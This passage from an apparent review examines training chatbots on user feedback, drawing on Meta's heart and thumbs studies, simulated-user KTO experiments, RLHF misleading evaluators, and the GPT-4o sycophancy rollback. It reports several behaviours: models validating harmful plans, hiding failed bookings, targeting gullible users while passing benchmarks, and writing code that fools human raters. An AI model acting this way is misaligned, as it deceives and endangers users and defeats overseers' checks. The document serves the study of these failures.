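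The mathematics gives some reason to expect reward models and KTO to fail differently. A reward model can keep scoring new responses long after they stop resembling the rated ones. KTO never scores new responses, but it also can't detect when the policy starts writing text that isn't in the log. It is unknown which problem does more harm when the training data is real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the best evidence from real users covers only reward models.

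### Hearts as a reward

Unlike the controlled tests, Meta's study of heart reactions counted how real users reacted to the trained models. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to users coming back. When a user's share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

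Their classifier, trained with log loss, treats a heart as 1 and no heart as 0. To check it, the researchers averaged its scores for each of ten earlier models on the same 10,000 prompts. The averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta measured in the rate of hearts from live users. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, which would still make the classifier useful for predicting users' reactions. But Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, so the test didn't show whether the classifier would stay accurate once models were trained to raise its scores.

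Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, both trained on annotators' comparisons. The weight on the heart classifier was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

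| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

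Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The margin of error is 19% to 37% for that increase and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. The classifier's score rose by 18% and 33%, roughly in line with what users did. This experiment would show no overoptimization if live hearts were the gold score, but users gave more hearts to models that were worse in other ways.

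All the models were trained for helpfulness, including the one without a heart reward. Han and colleagues attribute the heart-trained models' lower helpfulness to competition between the two goals. They give no helpfulness score for the model before this training, so the heart-trained models may have improved less rather than become worse than they were at the start.

### Why the model said goodbye

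The changes in the responses themselves are clearer. Both heart-trained models became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the model with the larger heart weight said goodbye each time.

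Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The classifier learned this correlation, and training then made goodbyes more common, even though a goodbye had usually come at the end of a conversation that was already good.

Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. An additional 2.1% of messages contained "bye", and if each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and considered it useful only for tone and style.

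The habit developed even though the classifier scored each response on its own. Suppose an ordinary message has a 0.1% chance of a heart and a goodbye has a 0.2% chance. Scored alone, the goodbye is better. But if an ordinary message would be followed by five more, a model trained to maximize total hearts would average 0.006 hearts by continuing and only 0.002 by saying goodbye. It would have an incentive to prolong the conversation rather than end it early. Training on separate labels removes the incentive to prolong conversations, as the label reading predicts, but a model can still learn which single messages attract praise.

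The drop in follow-up questions probably has a similar cause. A user who gets a useful question is more likely to answer it than to give it a heart, and the classifier counts the missing heart as a zero. In one comparison, the higher-scoring response offered resources to an unhappy user, while the lower-scoring one ended by asking what was wrong.

### Limits on the reward weight

Han and colleagues tried several weights and judged that a heart weight of 0.1 gave the better balance. They saw no repetitive goodbyes from that model and reported no visible reward hacking. However, the share of its responses containing "bye" had already nearly tripled, so the smaller weight mostly kept the habit from becoming obvious. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 produced about a third of the total gain in hearts and more than half of the total rise in goodbyes.

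A weight that is safe for one training run may be unsafe for another, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores, the penalty for drift and the length of training. Longer training at a weight of 0.1 could produce the same behaviour as shorter training at 0.3.

Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the classifier sometimes penalized valid refusals. The researchers also tried filtering out such examples with a safety classifier, but this made little difference, and they relied on the safety reward instead. Violations still rose slightly in both models trained on hearts.

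Han and colleagues suggest that future training count the heart score only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. With a weighted sum, a high enough heart score can make up for an unhelpful answer, which a minimum helpfulness score would prevent. The helpfulness model should give "bye" a passing score when the user is leaving but not when it is a reply to a greeting. The team had also used a separate set of prompts for each reward model, so responses to the prompts used to train for hearts apparently received no helpfulness score. They have not reported a test of the constraint, and it would work only where the helpfulness model gives the problem responses low scores.

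### Biases in predictors of thumbs-up

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of another Meta product, in which people chat with characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team produced 15 versions of the model over about a year and tested most of them on live users for a week at a time. Their goal was engagement, which they measured in two ways. Breadth reflects how regularly users were active during the week, and depth reflects how much those who were active at all used the product. Neither measures response quality, since a flattering character could raise both.

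The team used two kinds of reward model. They trained the main one, a preference model, on annotators' comparisons of responses. Smaller classifiers predicted what a user would do next, such as press thumbs-up, give a heart or send another message within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues judged these classifiers unsuitable for direct use as rewards in reinforcement learning because they had found four biases.

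The researchers call the first problem delayed feedback. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and gave one to the final answer instead, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions. The same problem probably explains the lack of follow-up questions from Meta's other chatbot.

The second bias arose because users tended to press thumbs-up at the ends of conversations, where messages often contained thanks, good wishes and flattery. Two separate Meta teams found that users gave more approval around farewells, one team using data on hearts and the other on thumbs. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

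The ratio of positive to negative labels also varied widely between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifiers could use the activity as a shortcut to predict the label. The remaining bias was the classifiers' excessive reliance on signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation. A user who was already happy was likely to press thumbs-up, whatever the chatbot said next.

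These are all systematic errors, so more thumbs from the same users would reproduce them. Disagreement between annotators did much less harm in another of the team's experiments. Three annotators compared each pair of responses, and the researchers trained one preference model on only the unanimous verdicts and another on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for an untrained baseline. Although the annotators compared responses instead of giving thumbs, the result again supports the prediction that training can tolerate random error.

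### The failure of version 12

Most versions increased engagement, but V12, released in November 2024, did not. Breadth barely changed (+0.05%), and depth fell by 2.9% (margin of error 2.7 points). Before the release, a preference model had favoured V12's responses over the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably.

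The V12 failure is good evidence that a reward model's score can rise sharply without engagement improving, but it can't show that training on thumbs was the cause. Nie and colleagues cite the failure as one reason for keeping thumb predictors out of reinforcement learning. However, the 70.7% came from a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons, and scores from that type of model guided the reinforcement learning. The team experimented with thumb predictors as auxiliary rewards, but they never state the exact mix of rewards for V12.

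The thumb predictor would not have revealed the problem either. In a small study, its results closely matched those of the preference model, and its scores trended upward from V7 to V12.

How V12's responses changed is also uncertain. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp increase in emoji in V11 and V12, followed by a correction, but their results table shows emoji in only 16.7% of V12's responses, compared with 20.2% for V10 and 27.8% for the first version.

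### Limits on the win rate

After V12, the team set a new limit. The reward model should prefer a new version less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. This limits how far the proxy score may rise in one round. It has an advantage over limiting KL divergence, because in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score's relation to the proxy score varied less between training methods than its relation to KL divergence did.

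The results for the released versions do not support the 65% figure very well.

| Version | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
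| V13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

V11 and V14 had the two largest gains in breadth, but both were above 65% on user prompts, so the rule would have blocked them if strictly applied. The team writes that V13 to V15 kept to the limit, but V14 did so only when measured with a second preference model, which compares two responses directly and on which it scored 64.0%. Image generation also contributed to the gains of V9 and V10, so the table does not isolate the effect of training on rewards.

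V12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14, and at most 6 for any other version with a higher win rate on user prompts. Nie and colleagues now also treat a large gap as a warning sign. This seems the more useful check, because a real improvement should usually show up on both sets of prompts. However, any threshold for the gap is partly a guess, because only one version has clearly failed.

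### Thumbs for ranking samples

Nie and colleagues kept two of the user-behaviour classifiers, for thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, but used them only to help rank samples. For each prompt, a model writes several responses, and the team keeps the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. The next version learns to imitate the selected responses. Ranking can only choose among responses that an existing model writes. Picking the best of four, for example, shifts the output distribution by at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence, whereas reinforcement learning can keep raising the score with each update.

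Ranking responses to the same prompt also cancels out differences in how often activities get a thumbs-up, but the threshold can bring those differences back. If romantic role-play gets more thumbs-up and the thumb score counts towards the threshold, more role-play responses will pass, and the next version will train on more role-play.

Meta's other chatbot developed a habit of saying goodbye even though its training also ranked responses. Han and colleagues picked the best of four responses, as the character team did, but repeated this for about 10,000 steps, and the small changes added up. The character team's approach is more cautious mainly because the thumb score only supplements an annotator-based score. How safe the approach is depends on how much weight the thumb score has and how many rounds of selection the developer runs.

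Some unwanted habits come from the conversation rather than the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so they could not affect the score. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because language models copy the style of earlier turns. The team now cleans the prompts as well as the reward data. Copying may also have contributed to the repeated goodbyes in Meta's other chatbot, because the conversation already contained one farewell when the model wrote the next.

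Finally, the team keeps its data up to date. A preference model trained on data up to October 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices on 55.7% of the pairs in the next batch, and retraining with that batch included raised the figure to 72.5%. In another live test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more engagement depth than the same training on older prompts. New data can correct an outdated reward model, but it will still include the thumbs-ups that users give as they say goodnight.

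## Exploitation of raters: simulated users, human evaluators and GPT-4o

Williams and colleagues studied responses that deceive or harm the user and get a thumbs-up anyway. These are worse than a chatbot saying goodbye too early, which the user can see is a mistake. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training, with repeated rounds of KTO on the approval of simulated users.

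### How the simulated thumbs worked

In each round, the current model talked with a fresh set of simulated users, and a second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated every response from 1 to 10. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth. They trained the model on these conversations with one pass of KTO, then started the next round with the updated model. They ranked conversations because the simulated users were bad at following instructions to give thumbs only occasionally. Since the labels depended on rank, a decent response could get a thumbs-down just because others in its round were better.

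Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice. They fell into four settings.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk (one response) | Is tempted by drugs, theft, violence or the like, and wants encouragement | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking (two responses) | Wants a ticket or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
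| Action advice (two responses) | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics (one response) | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In therapy talk, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether it was all right to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep the inventory looking right so that nobody would notice. In action advice, a transplant patient was considering skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The model told the patient to trust their gut and congratulated them when they reported feeling wonderful without the pills.

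These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues were surprised, because KTO can learn only from responses that the model produces, and the original model produced almost nothing harmful outside action advice. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up which slight differences between harmless responses raise the rating. The same pattern appeared with Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

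In the two-response settings, the researchers averaged the ratings over the conversation and gave both responses the same label. This matters most in action advice. A simulated user who took the harmful step came back happy and rated the next response highly, so averaging also raised the label on the advice that led to the step. Labelling each response separately would have removed that incentive, as the optimality-label reading predicts. Separate labels would have changed nothing in therapy talk or politics, where each conversation had a single response and the model still learned to cause harm.

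### Singling out 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is plausible for booking, where users can't see a failed tool call, but less so for therapy talk, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to validation, while the others preferred responses that encouraged growth and set limits. Before each conversation, the model saw a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot's memory function keeps. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

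When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to behave harmfully with them, while behaving properly with everyone else. In one example, the researchers gave a trained model the same message twice, from a restaurant owner named Mateo who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When his profile included the word "independent", the model offered to explore the causes of his stress. When it included "gullible", the model said that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

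A small example helps explain why 2% is enough. Suppose gameable users approve of validation 90% of the time and of candid advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of validation 20% of the time and of candid advice 80% of the time. A model that cannot tell the groups apart gets the most approval by giving candid advice, as long as gameable users are a minority. If they make up 2% of users, candid advice gets 79% approval and validation gets 21%. But a policy can respond differently to each prompt, so if the profile shows that a user is gameable, validation gets more approval from that user, however rare such users are. The profile doesn't have to be conclusive. Validation has the higher expected approval once the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 50%. Starting from 2%, a trait that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among other users is enough to pass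 that threshold.

The trait the model uses to target users can be meaningless. In one follow-up, half of the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another follow-up, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It made many more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

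Paid annotators are harder to target than chatbot users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its response. It can exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but not one person's dependence or loneliness. Chatbot users often reveal such things. In a talk on *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll was asked whether a developer could train a model to identify gameable users and leave them out of training. He thought the idea might have merit, since the trained model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the trait that made a user vulnerable, but he had not tried it.

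### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round, splitting two public sets of harmlessness preference pairs into good and bad examples for KTO. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that these examples came from other conversations. They taught the model to refuse harmful requests in general, but every rating from a gameable therapy user still favoured validation, and the model could fit both sets of data by behaving differently in each context.

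Next, they had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations before training and remove those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried a generic instruction, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none eliminated it.

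The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from those that remained. Some of these were borderline, and if slightly more validating responses still get better ratings, training can make the model more validating than any response in the data. In booking and action advice, the filter missed much of the harm because it was subtle, even though the researchers had given the filter the failed tool calls and instructed it to count hiding an error from the user as deception.

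In the booking task, filtering changed the kind of deception. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After ordinary training on thumbs feedback, the model invented dates and a price. After training with the filter, it said that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass, without mentioning that the system had failed. A user will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but may never suspect that advice about subtitles was a way to avoid reporting an error. Carroll compares such fixes to whack-a-mole, because the reason to manipulate the user remains after each one. Uesato and colleagues' agents likewise learned to move the blocks too slowly to be detected.

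### Why standard tests missed the harm

The researchers then tested the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where higher scores are worse. One sycophancy test measures how far a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether a model gives more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claims to like it. The toxicity test measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic.

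| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on thumbs | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

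The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. The one trained with safety data looked much safer than the original but still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked. The test questions contain no profile of a vulnerable user, so nothing in them would trigger the targeted behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue, although nobody planted it here. They recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which only the developer can do.

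Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers told a trained model to write out its reasoning before responding, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never involved written reasoning. It rarely stated a manipulative aim, but in one example it wrote that it should validate an addict's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". These passages are weak evidence about intent, because the instruction pressed the model to question its own motives again and again, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its response.

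### Whether KTO was to blame

Williams and colleagues attribute the harm to the feedback rather than to KTO, and their early results support this. They first used a form of expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate its best-rated conversations and ignores the worst. The results were similar, but they switched to KTO because expert iteration was slower and less reliable. Expert iteration has no reference point and no thumbs-down, so the harm can't depend on those parts of KTO.

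These early runs are the only comparison between methods. The researchers did not fit a reward model to the same thumbs data and train a policy against it. An accurate reward model would reward manipulation just as the simulated users did, but an inaccurate one might miss the small group of gameable users, or might confuse validation with warmth and spread the behaviour to everyone. The experiments don't show whether it is safer to train on the feedback directly or through a reward model.

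The simulated users are a larger limitation. The researchers instructed them to approve of validation, so the experiments show how a model responds to such approval, but not how many real people would give it. Some situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful step always enjoyed it at first. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users rate this way, which the studies of flattery and of thumbs ratings for Claude make likely. But these users would be harder to recognize than simulated ones whose profiles all describe the same trait. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, expecting more manipulation, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

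### Human evaluators and convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well human evaluators could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human feedback. In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

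For the stories, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models in turn. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' responses. For the programs, there was too little human data to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written roughly two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a different 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two easiest tests.

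They then recruited 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork to judge the story answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each story answer or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments. They did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after |
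|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Each story question has two possible answers, so both versions chose the same wrong one, and the increase there comes entirely from better arguments for it. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it contradicted itself less. The model trained on programming wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58% but failed the first test that an evaluator tried.

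Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. Most of them got worse at judging, including 71% and 76% of those judging stories. With only ten evaluators, the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049). When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

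### The challenge of 2026

Researchers often cited this study as evidence that ordinary training on feedback teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Carroll also co-led the work on simulated users.) They noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. Training therefore couldn't teach the model to answer correctly, and could reward only how convincing its arguments sounded.

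Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. They then kept the other changes but again truncated the policy's text and hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell while the reward rose. The programming task had a milder version of this fault. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

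The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators don't have time to check everything. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions this and that a company would treat it as a bug. Their own evidence is also partial, since they reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat any of the human evaluations. The measured error rates still hold for those models and evaluators, but they are probably much too high as an estimate of the effect of normal training.

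In the disputed setup, the chatbot is missing most of the document and the rater hasn't read it. Developers can fix the first fault, but the second is normal when users give thumbs feedback. A tenant, for example, may ask a chatbot to review a lease to avoid reading it. Chandna and colleagues either fixed both faults or left both in. Nobody has tested the combination closest to everyday use, in which the model has the full text and the rater doesn't. In that case, the model could learn to answer correctly, but the reward would do little to encourage correct answers.

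Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in a commercial system, and attribute that case to training on user feedback rather than annotators' judgments.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

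OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes thumbs as one of the signals the company regularly uses to shape the model. Three days later, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used thumbs this way, since it had been collecting them for years. OpenAI's two explanations are compatible if it had earlier used thumbs for something other than a direct reward, such as choosing training examples, but neither establishes this.

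OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but noted that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The formula for the best policy shows how both can be true. OpenAI has not given the real weights in either account, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary reward puts a candid response 0.20 ahead of a flattering one, while the thumbs reward and one other change each favour the flattering response by 0.12. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability and β = 0.1, the candid response is 7.4 times as likely as the flattering one under the primary reward alone, and 2.2 times as likely with either change added. With both changes, the flattering response becomes 1.5 times as likely as the candid one. Testing changes one at a time can therefore miss the problem.

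### What the tests missed

OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not asked the experts to look for it. The company chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

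OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in A/B tests. If a model has been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, a rise in those ratings shows that the training worked but is weak evidence of better quality. Meta's live test of heart reactions had the same weakness, but Han and colleagues also measured helpfulness and safety, so they could see what had worsened as the model earned more hearts.

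Later reporting suggests that the warnings were stronger than "slightly off". For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder adds that the investigation found about 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to the chatbot, including three deaths, and that OpenAI still treats returning users as a key measure of success.

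This reporting also complicates the case against thumbs feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Altman and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The new thumbs reward therefore can't have been the only thing that drew those users in. Returning to a chatbot is also a different signal from giving a thumbs-up.

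### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

Some parts of OpenAI's explanation are facts about what it did and observed. It added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, got the test results it described, released the model despite the testers' doubts, and then withdrew it. Its causal claims are more tentative. The company wrote that the changes "may have played a part", that it believed they had weakened the primary signal, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not report in either account that it had retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would have directly measured the reward's contribution.

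The inference is still reasonable, because people rate affirming replies higher in controlled experiments, and a reward based on their ratings should push a model towards such replies. But the episode is weaker evidence about thumbs feedback than its fame suggests, because at least three things changed at once.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but in its first account it said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

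### Whether thumbs belong in the reward

Williams and colleagues oppose optimizing for user feedback "in no uncertain terms", though they expect companies to do it anyway because it is profitable. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is only a correlation, but their experiments show a possible mechanism. When thumbs are part of the reward, some users will give a thumbs-up to harmful behavior, and a capable model that remembers its users can learn which ones. Nie and colleagues at Meta also kept their thumb predictors out of reinforcement learning, for the more practical reason that the predictors were biased.

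OpenAI, by contrast, describes the thumbs signal as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and blames the balance between signals. Meta's results with a small weight on hearts give this view some support, as does the Anthropic reward model that did not increase disempowering responses even though users tended to like such responses.

The failed safety training in the simulated experiments is not strong evidence against balancing user feedback with a second reward. That training added good behaviour in other conversations, whereas a second reward would score the same response that the user liked. The filter is a closer comparison because it evaluated those responses. It helped most where the harm was obvious to an outside judge, and least where the model hid a failed booking or played down a risk. A second signal can offset a thumbs-up only if it detects what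 the user missed. It must also do so for every group of users, since harm to 2% of them would barely change an average over all conversations.

A developer could drop thumbs-up from the reward and keep thumbs-down, on the grounds that flattered users rarely complain. But in the booking setting, users tended to give negative feedback when the model correctly admitted that the system had failed. Developers could avoid penalizing these honest responses by having someone read the conversations that get a thumbs-down before deciding what the model should learn from them, but paying reviewers would mean that thumbs were no longer a cheap signal.
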